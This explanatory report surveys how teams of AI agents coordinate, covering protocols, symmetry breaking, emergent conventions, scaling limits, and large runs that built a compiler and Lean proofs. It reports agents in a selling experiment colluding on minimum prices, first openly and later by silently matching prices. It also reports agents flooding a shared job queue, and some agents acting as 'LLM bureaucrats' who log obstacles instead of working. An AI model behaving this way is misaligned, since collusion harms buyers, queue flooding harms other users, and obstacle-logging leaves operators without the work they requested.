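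Still, better models may need less written help. Anthropic also had groups of four agents discuss decisions freely, with each agent holding different facts, as in HiddenBench. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Without a prescribed organization, Mythos 5 thus came close to the accuracy that a much smaller model reached with a written prompt in the experiment by He and colleagues. The tasks differed, however, and Anthropic didn't report how many tokens the discussions used. Token use matters because a protocol that no longer improves the answers can still be worthwhile if it shortens the discussion.

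### What was known before the work began

Much of the disagreement among these studies disappears if one asks how much anybody knew about the work before it started.

| Work | Known beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench decisions | How agents could read and pass on facts, which was enough to work out a hub | The written organization did better |
| Twenty small functions | Every function and dependency | Work assigned beforehand did better |
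| Dochkina's planning tasks | The kind of task, but not which contributions it would need | Free roles in a fixed order beat central assignment |
| Anthropic's game | The genre and little else | Prescribed roles made little difference |

A written protocol saves negotiation by settling questions in advance, but it can settle only those that somebody can already answer. The designers of HiddenBench's hub didn't need to know the facts of any decision, only that each agent would hold some of them, which was true every time. Nobody could say in advance, however, which files the fantasy game would need.

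Another experiment by Anthropic shows that agents can benefit from choosing their own work when important information is missing. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, 45 copies of Mythos Preview shared a forum and decided for themselves where to look. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw. The self-organizing agents gained mainly by searching places that the assignments had left out. About half of the flaws they found lay outside the core code that the independent agents were assigned to search, and within the core code both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

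*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group as the programming experiment, varied the task but kept the models and team size the same. A lead agent wrote a plan that listed the subtasks, their dependencies and which agent would do each subtask. The plan was fixed in one version, while in the other, called LATTE, the agents revised it as they worked. Each team had five agents, running on either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

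| | Fixed plan | Plan that agents could revise |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a software library, with all functions known | 40% | 40% |
| Analyzing an unfamiliar data set | 88% | 96% |
| Finding and repairing unknown bugs | 44% | 100% |

The fixed and revisable plans were equally accurate when the team had a list of the functions to write from the start. When the team had to find the bugs first, the fixed plan failed more than half the time. Even on the library task, the revisable plan saved tokens and time because idle agents could claim work. Across all tasks, the lead agent took work back from a slow agent in 36% of runs, which addresses the main weakness of fixed assignment.

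The study also tested teams without any plan, which scored 74% over all three tasks, compared with 80% for LATTE and 58% for the fixed plan. The difference between 74% and 80% could be due to chance, but in successful runs the teams without a plan used nearly three times as many tokens as LATTE. They also overwrote each other's work about 35 times per run, compared with about four times under LATTE. MetaGPT, with five fixed roles, scored 34%. LATTE's developers wrote the tasks and tested only teams of five, so an independent comparison might find a smaller advantage.

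LATTE is also a protocol written in advance, but most of its rules concern how to change the plan. It has seven operations. Any agent can add a subtask. Workers can claim a subtask that is ready to start and mark it as finished. Only the lead agent can assign a subtask, take it back, close it early or order a check. The software processes these changes one at a time, so two agents can't both get the same subtask. The rules are the same whether a team is fixing 3 bugs or 30. A much larger project used a similar arrangement. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, copies of Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days by working on a shared tree of statements that came to include 29,500 intermediate theorems.

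An insurer could divide its storm protocol in the same way. Before the season starts, it knows that every damaged house needs an inspection before anyone sets a price, that two inspectors shouldn't visit the same house, and that somebody must take over when an inspector falls behind. It can write those rules once and give them to every copy. It doesn't know which streets will flood, so the copies have to decide after the storm where to send the 40 inspectors.

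## Shared conventions and collisions among identical agents

Agents that share a protocol can sometimes coordinate without sending each other messages. If the protocol specifies what each agent does in a given situation, and all the agents can see the situation, each can work out its own part and what the others will do. For example, copies of a model working for an insurer could divide a list of flooded streets this way if each copy had its own number and they all used the same rule for assigning streets to numbers.

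### The locker-room agreement

Robot soccer gave researchers an early reason to write such rules. In a simulated league of the 1990s, each player ran as a separate program, and all 22 players on the field shared one unreliable channel. A player could hear one message every 200 milliseconds, so if everyone talked as fast as possible, each would hear only one message in 42. In *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, Stone and Veloso (1999) therefore settled as much as they could before the game, in what they called a locker-room agreement.

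The agreement lists the team's formations and the rules for changing between them. The team starts with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. Each player tracks the score and the clock. If the team is losing by at least as many goals as there are minutes left, each player switches to a formation with four forwards. If it is winning by at least that many, each switches to one with eight defenders. When the team is two goals down with a minute left, every player can therefore expect its teammates to attack, although nobody has announced the change.

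At a corner kick, five players must take up set places. Each player calculates which assignment of players to places requires the least total movement. All of them get the same answer because they use the home positions in the current formation, not where players are actually standing, which each player sees imperfectly.

The agreement also reduces collisions between messages. When a player asks all its teammates where they are, they wait for different times based on their uniform numbers before replying. If player 8 asks, player 9 answers at once, player 7 after 200 milliseconds, player 10 after 400 and player 6 after 600. In 50 trials, an average of 8.1 of the ten replies got through, compared with only one when everyone answered at once.

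A team with flexible positions and planned plays won 34 of 38 games against an otherwise identical team that had neither. This shows that the plays were good, but it doesn't measure the value of having a shared plan over having none, since the losing team also had a shared plan, only a cruder one.

The method works only if the players agree about the score and the time. A player that misses a cue ends up in the wrong formation. To correct this, Stone and Veloso had every message include the sender's current formation and the time it took effect, so that a player that hears of a newer formation can adopt it. Players also never stop to wait for a message.

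### One hint that informs four players

Human teams make locker-room agreements too, and the soccer rules are simple enough for people to follow. The card game Hanabi allows agreements that demand much more calculation. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colors with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a few tokens on a hint, which identifies all the cards of one color or rank in a teammate's hand. The game ends if the team plays three wrong cards.

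An ordinary hint mainly helps the player who receives it. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) describes two codes, adapted from a puzzle about guessing the color of one's own hat, that let a single hint inform all four teammates. In the simpler one, the recommendation strategy, every hand has a value from 0 to 7. Values 0 to 3 tell the player holding the hand to play the first, second, third or fourth card, and values 4 to 7 mean the player should discard the first, second, third or fourth card. A fixed list of priorities determines the value, so everyone who can see a hand assigns it the same number.

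Each possible hint also has a number. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to the left counts as 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a color hint counts as 4, 5, 6 or 7 in the same order. The player giving the hint adds up the four values, divides by 8 and announces the remainder. If the values are 3, 5, 0 and 6, the sum is 14 and the remainder is 6, so the player gives a color hint to the third player. Each teammate then subtracts from the remainder the three values they can see, adding 8 if the result is negative.

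| Teammate | Values the teammate sees | Calculation | Own value | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 0, 6 | 6 − 11 = −5 | 3 | Play the fourth card |
| Second | 3, 0, 6 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 5 | Discard the second card |
| Third | 3, 5, 6 | 6 − 14 = −8 | 0 | Play the first card |
| Fourth | 3, 5, 0 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 6 | Discard the third card |

A choice among eight hints carries three bits of information, but each of the four teammates gains three bits because each already knows every value in the sum except one.

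Instructions can go out of date. If two players each hold a red 2, the hint may tell both to play it, and the second play will be a mistake. Under the code, a player therefore follows an instruction to play only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one card has been played and the team has made fewer than two mistakes. In simulations, teams often made two mistakes but never a third.

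The other code, the information strategy, tells players what their cards are. Every player keeps a table of the 25 possible identities of each of the 20 cards in the players' hands, and updates it using only information that all players share. Each hint concerns the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable. A fixed rule sorts that card's remaining possible identities into eight groups, and the number of the correct group is the hand's value. Two hints are enough to identify any card that can still be useful.

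For comparison, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 language models at Hanabi and gives a range for experienced human players.

| Players | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Programs using the recommendation strategy | 23.00 |
| Programs using the information strategy | 24.68 |
| Programs that cheat by looking at their own cards | 24.87 |
| Experienced people | About 18 to 23 |
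| Best language models | About 15 to 18 |

The comparison is rough because the programs played in groups of five, while the language models played in groups of two to five. Language models' scores also depend heavily on the test. An earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, gave DeepSeek R1 only 6 points in two-player games, but Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. Still, the information strategy scores within 0.2 points of cheating and reached a perfect score in about 750,000 simulated games. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) describes a later program of this type that gets a perfect score in about 90% of four-player games.

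People could use some of these protocols. The inventors of the two codes thought that players could learn the recommendation strategy "with just a little practice". Enthusiasts also study long written systems of conventions, and one who blogs as vEnhance recalls rarely getting a perfect score before learning such a system, even on a website that tracked what every player knew. The information strategy is a better example of a protocol too laborious for people, and its inventors concede that it is hard to use in practice.

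Conventional software played those million games, however, and unlike a language model, it never loses track of a table. When Ramesh and colleagues made four strong models keep their own records of what each player knew, instead of getting them from the game's software, average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points. Errors in these records would do more harm under the information strategy, because a player with a wrong table would also misread later hints. A harness could keep the tables and do the arithmetic, but ordinary code would then carry out most of the protocol.

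### The price of a private code

A code like this fails if even one player doesn't know it. A newcomer would take the color hint literally, ignore it if it was given to someone else, and give hints that the others would misread.

Researchers met this problem when they trained programs to play Hanabi with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Such programs develop private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player that hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tested how much programs depend on such conventions by pairing programs from separate training runs, which is known as cross-play.

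The paper's remedy, Other-Play, relabels interchangeable things such as colors at random during training. If one partner's blue may be the other's red, "blue" can't come to mean "leftmost", so the program has to find a way of playing that doesn't depend on the labels. This improved cross-play, but it left room for conventions based on anything that the training didn't relabel. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) went further and trained programs to interpret a partner's move without assuming any convention. It reports these scores for three players:

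| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-Belief Learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 |

The programs without conventions did almost equally well in self-play and with strangers, but in self-play they scored about 3.5 points less than the Other-Play programs. The Other-Play programs scored 6.6 points less with strangers than in self-play.

Language models seem to lose fewer points than specialized programs when paired with a different partner. Ramesh and colleagues put one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 points with its own copies, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two. In five-player teams, where Grok took a fifth of the turns, it added about 1.7 points. One likely reason is that both models take hints at face value, as most people do, so they rely on few private conventions that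 a different partner wouldn't share. That would also help explain why they score lower than the specialized programs. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models.

Copies that follow a written protocol can face the same difficulty when they deal with another company's agents, or when some of them still have an older version. A partial remedy, similar to Stone and Veloso's time stamps, is to include the sender's protocol version in each message. The receiver can then at least detect when it shouldn't decode the message.

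### Why identical agents collide

Copies that start the same task with the same prompt have nothing to distinguish them, unlike Hanabi players, who each see different cards, or soccer players, who wear different numbers. The lack of differences helps the copies when they all need to make the same choice, but causes problems when they need to make different ones.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors sometimes cannot choose a leader from among themselves. Suppose that several processors form a ring, run the same program, start in the same state, have no identity numbers and never act at random. In the first round, each sends the same messages to its neighbors, so each also receives the same messages and moves to the same new state. The same thing happens in every later round. If one processor ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same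 moment, so no program can make them choose just one.

The same thing happens when agents in a ring each try to pick a different color from their neighbors. If all start out red and follow the rule "switch if you match your neighbor", they all turn blue together, then red again, and so on forever. *LoopBench* (2025), which tests language models on this kind of task, leaves deterministic rules like this one out of its comparisons because they "provably fail in symmetric cycles".

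Language models usually act partly at random, but copies in the same situation sample from the same probability distribution, which may strongly favor one option. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of its game-building task, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. If each copy has a 60% chance of picking this name, any two copies will both pick it 36% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to each build something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have messaged each other to avoid the duplication, but didn't. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and often run on different models.

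Telling copies of a model that they are playing each other doesn't always help them coordinate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of 13 models that they were playing a one-round game against the same model, with no chance to communicate. Scores ran from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard game-theoretic solution without communication. Many models did well when both players gained by choosing the same action. When both gained by choosing different actions, several small models scored below −0.5, worse than tossing a coin would have done. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games, so better models can overcome some of the difficulty. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test those two in larger teams because of the cost. The smaller models did much worse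 in teams of two or three, especially with three possible actions instead of two.

Collisions can also happen when agents correct an error together. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number and the group's total has to match a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns how far the total was from the target. If the total of three players is 30 too low and each adds 30, it becomes 60 too high. Groups of people corrected about 77% of the error on average, while groups of language models overshot and corrected about 139%. In large groups, 19% of the human players kept the same number for a whole game, which left the correction to the others. No language model did this in any group.

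When players learned the size of the error, people solved the game faster than every model in small and large groups, but two DeepSeek models were slightly faster than people in groups of four to seven. When players learned only the direction of the error, all the models were faster than people in groups of two or three, and some were faster in larger groups. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may hold back more. A written rule could replace this restraint. If only player 1 may change its number after the first round, and it can choose any number, a group of any size hits the target in the second round.

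### Identity numbers, locks and random draws

Symmetry breaking is any device that makes identical agents act differently. One example is a rule that only player 1 may move. This rule requires each copy to have an identity number, which a harness can assign when the copy starts. A number isn't enough by itself. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls without communicating. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. Labeling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help. With randomness switched off, the copies never finished the task, because the labels didn't determine who should take which ball. After each collision, both copies changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

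Yuan and colleagues also asked each copy to predict its partner's choice and respond to it. This helped somewhat when the copies had to split up, but each copy predicted correctly only about 30% of the time, because its partner was using the same reasoning to avoid it. More randomness separated the copies on some turns but made them fail more often when both had to choose the same ball.

A different prompt had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for predicting the partner, on a test that Yuan and colleagues designed themselves. The prompt told each copy to work out from the scene whether a target needed one agent or all of them, divide the labor among the whole team, and take the part that went with its own role. For example, two copies might both conclude that the Leader takes the first half of the list and the Follower the second. For work as predictable as collecting balls, an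 operator could write the division into the protocol, as Stone and Veloso did with uniform numbers. The prompt is more useful when nobody knows beforehand whether a target needs one agent or several.

A lock, by contrast, doesn't require dividing the work in advance. It is a record in the harness that only one agent can hold at a time. An agent that wants to edit a file or visit a house first asks for the lock, and the software grants it to the agent whose request it processes first, so the agents can remain identical. LATTE, the system with the revisable plan, used locks to prevent two agents from claiming the same subtask. However, agents have to wait for locks, and one that stalls while holding a lock blocks the others until the software takes it back.

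Random draws need neither numbers nor a central record, but they can't guarantee success. Yuan and colleagues prove that if N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Identical copies that choose targets independently have the best chance of avoiding collisions when every target is equally likely to be chosen. If 40 copies each pick one of 10,000 damaged houses at random, the chance that no two pick the same house is about 92%. If they pick among 40 districts instead, the chance is practically zero. A rule that sends copy 1 to district 1, copy 2 to district 2 and so on would avoid collisions every time.

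Random draws are more useful when a resource can serve several agents and an occasional overload does little harm. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of seven electric cars sharing two charging stations. If each car tries to charge with a probability of 2/7, two cars try on average, and more than two try in about 32% of rounds. Johnson compared this calculated baseline with groups of agents that learned from experience or used different models. When the resource was scarce, random draws caused the fewest overloads, and identical agents that learned caused the most because they learned the same lessons and acted alike. When the resource could serve more than about half of the agents, groups that learned and used different models did better than the draws. The models were old and small, with at most 410 million parameters,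 and the draws relied on the number of cars and stations, which the other agents didn't know.

The lack of any such device had a larger effect in one of Anthropic's experiments, in which agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times per second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This happened partly because the agents were alike and all quickly arrived at the same extreme solution. Each agent also had a reason to ask more often as the others did, and people competing for concert tickets behave similarly. Network engineers have long prevented this problem with a short rule that makes a program wait for a random time after a refusal, and longer after each further refusal. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on such rules, but adds that its success would depend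 on the agents' instructions and their tendency to cooperate.

### Conventions that nobody wrote

Agents can also arrive at a common choice without a written rule. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) notes that groups of tens of agents can develop social conventions. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tests how large such groups can become.

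In the experiment Öz (2026) describes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, each agent started with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again, until each agent had done so about ten times. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree or to follow the majority.

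Most models followed the majority anyway. Let m be the difference between the two camps divided by the number of agents. For nine of the ten models measured in groups of 50, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P = ½ · (1 + tanh(βm)),

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The same formula describes how atoms align in a magnet. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents prefer the first option, so that m = 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses it with a probability of 55%, hardly more than chance. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, and each new supporter raises it further.

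Below β = 1, no lasting majority forms. A group of N agents needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of N to reach complete agreement in a reasonable time, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group they examined. The evidence is thinner for the largest groups, and the time to agreement for 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo comes from a single run.

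The study compares these limits with Dunbar's number, a contested estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents had no relationships to maintain and only read a list. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The agents did not have to divide any work. A strong tendency to follow the majority would make dividing work harder, because the agents would all choose the same part.

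Reaching agreement this way also requires much more reading than following a written rule. If 1,000 agents each make ten choices and read 999 others' choices every time, they read about 10 million entries to settle a question that one sentence in the prompt could have settled. Unlike a written rule, though, this method doesn't require anyone to foresee the question.

For the same reason, agents can adopt a convention that nobody wanted them to have. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and instructed them to maximize their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents watched the public price listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

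## How coordination holds up as teams grow

Most of the teams described so far had fewer than 20 agents, while an insurer might want to run 1,000. If every member of a team of n agents may need to talk to every other, the team has

n(n − 1)/2

possible channels. That makes 10 channels for 5 agents, 1,225 for 50 and 499,500 for 1,000. If each of the insurer's 1,000 copies sent every other copy one 200-token update a day, each would have to read about 200,000 tokens of updates, enough to fill a fifth of a million-token context window.

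A hierarchy needs far fewer channels. If every supervisor handles ten agents, the 1,000 copies need 100 supervisors, 10 managers and one head, for a total of only 1,110 links. But a message between copies in distant branches has to go through five intermediaries. If each of them passes it on correctly 98% of the time, about one message in ten goes wrong. The head can also become a bottleneck.

A shared record, such as a task database, needs only one link per copy. Each copy writes down what it is doing and looks up what it needs, so two copies don't have to message each other to avoid visiting the same house. This works only if the copies keep the record up to date and can find the entries they need.

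Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used the formula for channels to help explain why software projects run late. "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," he wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a claim now known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop working to train the newcomers, the manager has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Adding copies of an AI model avoids most of the training, but the work still has to be divided again and each copy still has more colleagues to keep informed.

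Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents running on Kimi K2. The teams built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The average number of tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight members, then rose. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, and the measure doesn't include speed or software quality, so this doesn't make eight the best size. The researchers also tried a remedy of Brooks's, the "surgical team", in which specialists with narrow duties work around one central figure. Their version roughly matched existing agent frameworks in quality and token use, but took longer.

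### Teams in which each agent holds part of the data

Much larger teams took part in an experiment by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*. They divided the data for a problem equally among 2 to 100 copies of a model and asked all of them for the answer. The 30 tasks were of three kinds:

- In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can summarize its own data and one agent can combine the summaries.
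- In neighbor tasks, such as calculating a running total, each agent mainly needs a result from the agent before it.
- In all-to-all tasks, such as sorting a long list, any agent's data may affect any other agent's part of the answer.

The agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or use shared files, depending on the experiment. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the three models, with these success rates:

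| Team size | Aggregation | Neighbor | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 6% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

Averaged over all team sizes, DeepSeek succeeded 62% of the time on aggregation tasks and 12% on all-to-all tasks. The method of communication mattered less. Its overall success rate was 40% with broadcasts, 39% with direct messages and 32% with shared files.

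The agents were better at sharing information than at combining it. When they had to find the largest number, most sent their results to the same agent without being told to, which is close to the ideal arrangement. Across all aggregation tasks, 62% of DeepSeek's answers were exactly right, and its score rose to 88% when nearly right answers received credit. In some runs, agents received all the data but got the final calculation wrong, such as answering 619 instead of 620. In another run, 100 agents calculating a checksum submitted 12 different answers. A self-appointed leader made results worse on all-to-all tasks because it had too much data to process.

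The most common failure was submitting an answer too early, which happened in 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined for causes of failure. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of its team's 100 members. Agents also communicated less thoroughly as teams grew. In teams of 100, each agent sent about 14 messages on average, far too few to reach everyone directly.

The decline in the table is due partly to coordination and partly to larger problems. Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so a team of 100 faced a problem 50 times as large as a pair did. A single copy of GPT-OSS-120B, given all the data, solved 97% of aggregation tasks sized for two agents but only 20% of those sized for 100. Coordination also lowered success rates. On all-to-all tasks sized for 50 agents, the single copy succeeded 27% of the time, while teams of the same model never did. The exact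 loss is uncertain because two tables in the paper give different success rates for this model's teams.

These teams organized themselves. Liu and colleagues didn't test a written rule that no agent may answer before hearing from all the others, directly or through other agents, though such a rule would address the most common failure. They tested only open models from 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. Anthropic's groups running on Mythos 5 combined scattered facts far more often than groups running on its other models, so some of this weakness may disappear as models improve.

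### When a team does better than one agent

Dividing a task among agents makes sense only if the gain outweighs the work of putting the parts back together. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and software joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth and most complicated kind had both a coordinator and direct messages between members. Single agents and teams were allowed the same total computation. The current version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, up from 180 in the original.

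| Task | Change in success with a team instead of one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | −11% to +6% |
| Research on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

On a sixth benchmark, of command-line tasks, independent agents gained 2% and teams with a coordinator lost 19%.

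Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps that depend on each other: look up the recipe, move the stone to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A team split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

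The most complicated structure, which combined a coordinator with direct messages, brought these models no overall benefit. Teams using it succeeded 45% of the time, about the same as teams with only a coordinator (46%) and single agents (47%). They needed an average of 44 turns of reasoning, compared with 28 for teams with only a coordinator and 7 for single agents. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar coordination errors affected 12% of their work, compared with 2% for teams with only a coordinator.

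Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with the number of agents as

T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.72,

so that doubling a large team more than triples the turns. They fitted this formula to teams of at most four agents, and teams of different sizes also had different structures, so it is a poor guide to teams of hundreds. In a side test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its peak earlier in teams of equals.

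Their most robust finding is that a team rarely helps once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more tasks. But the experiment held the total budget fixed, so each added agent left less computation for the others. Operators of large teams usually want to spend more computation than one agent can use before a deadline, so they need to know whether the extra agents accomplish anything at all.

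### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux operating system.

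The agents had no leader and sent each other no messages. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version-control software that held the shared code, accepted only one file, and the other agent had to choose another task. After finishing its task, an agent merged its code with everyone else's and deleted the file. Each new session started without any knowledge of the project and spent considerable time learning its current state, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes. New copies therefore still need some of the training Brooks described, because they may know the rules but don't know how far the work has come.

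The locks worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could fix a different failure. They stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel is a single enormous program, so every agent hit the same first error. All 16 agents fixed that error and overwrote each other's changes, so the team accomplished no more than one agent would have.

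Carlini solved this himself by changing the test, and left the agents' coordination rules as they were. A new program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the selected files. Different selections exposed different faults, so the agents could work separately again.

Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add automatic tests that blocked such changes. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step of booting Linux on some processors, and the programs it compiled ran slowly. Carlini could not get the agents past several of these limits.

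### A textbook in a week

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate protocol that agents used to translate a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics into Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can verify each proof. Researchers from Meta and institutes in France and South Korea ran about 30,000 agents on Claude Opus 4.5 over one week, though not all at the same time.

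The protocol had eight roles. Sketchers translated a chapter's definitions and theorems without the proofs, and provers filled in one proof at a time. Every change then went to two reviewers, one who compared the mathematics with the book and one who checked naming, documentation and duplication. If both approved, the change joined a queue, where software tested it before adding it to the shared code. Agents reported problems in a shared issue list, which maintainers worked through. Three smaller groups removed outdated issues, searched for new ones and tracked progress toward 340 chosen definitions and theorems.

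The agents completed all 340 in about 130,000 lines of code, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Gloeckle and colleagues consider this close to or below the cost of human experts.

However, the process wasted a lot of work. About 3,500 runs ended with a change in the shared code. Nearly half of all runs were reviews, which don't produce changes, but about 4,700 runs stopped because some other problem blocked them. Restarts and technical faults cut off another 6,100, which had used half of the tokens. The queue was one cause of the waste, because by the time a change reached the front, it often no longer fitted the rest of the code, so an agent had to revise it and wait again. Some agents gave up and reported an issue, and the system responded by starting more agents, which made the queue longer.

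Other failures came from agents seeing only their own part of the book. Agents working on three different chapters separately defined the same mathematical object. An agent then wrote a common definition to replace all three. Two chapters eventually adopted it, but the third had 8,000 lines of code that depended on its own version, so the agents proved that the two definitions were equivalent and kept both.

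For a harder object, agents wrote two different definitions, both wrong. Provers proved whatever was true under the faulty definitions. When a theorem was false, they left comments and counterexamples, but no agent investigated the underlying problem. Lean couldn't detect the error because a proof can be correct even when its definition doesn't match the book's.

Gloeckle and colleagues also varied how strict the rules were. When they required agents to document every obstacle and the next steps, some became what the paper calls "LLM bureaucrats", which mostly recorded why a distant issue prevented them from working. With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated more code. The researchers adjusted the balance several times during the week. They also paused the run to have separate agents investigate what was blocking the remaining theorems. They think tracking dependencies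 between tasks, together with repairs they had already made and other improvements, could cut the cost to between a third and a tenth of what it was.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents produced the Lean version in 11 days in August 2026, using about six billion output tokens, and Anthropic announced it that September.

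According to Anthropic, the agents in earlier, failed attempts made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Prove2Me stores every statement in a graph that shows which other statements its proof depends on. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and others could look up which of these were ready to prove. Each proof had its own file, so agents rarely had to edit the same text. Plain-language descriptions helped them find results they could reuse.

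Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a check that the agents added themselves. They usually confirmed that a statement was true as written before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. People suggested priorities and offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the statement of the theorem itself.

The agents were poor at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a major part of the proof, and they finished it that evening. A schedule with fixed dates would have been useless, but the graph didn't need dates because it released each statement as soon as the results it relied on were available.

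*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Anthropic prescribed only that one lead divide the problem and assign the parts, and that the 999 helpers ask the lead about unclear tasks. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and submitted proofs through Git. They used a third as many output tokens as the August team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

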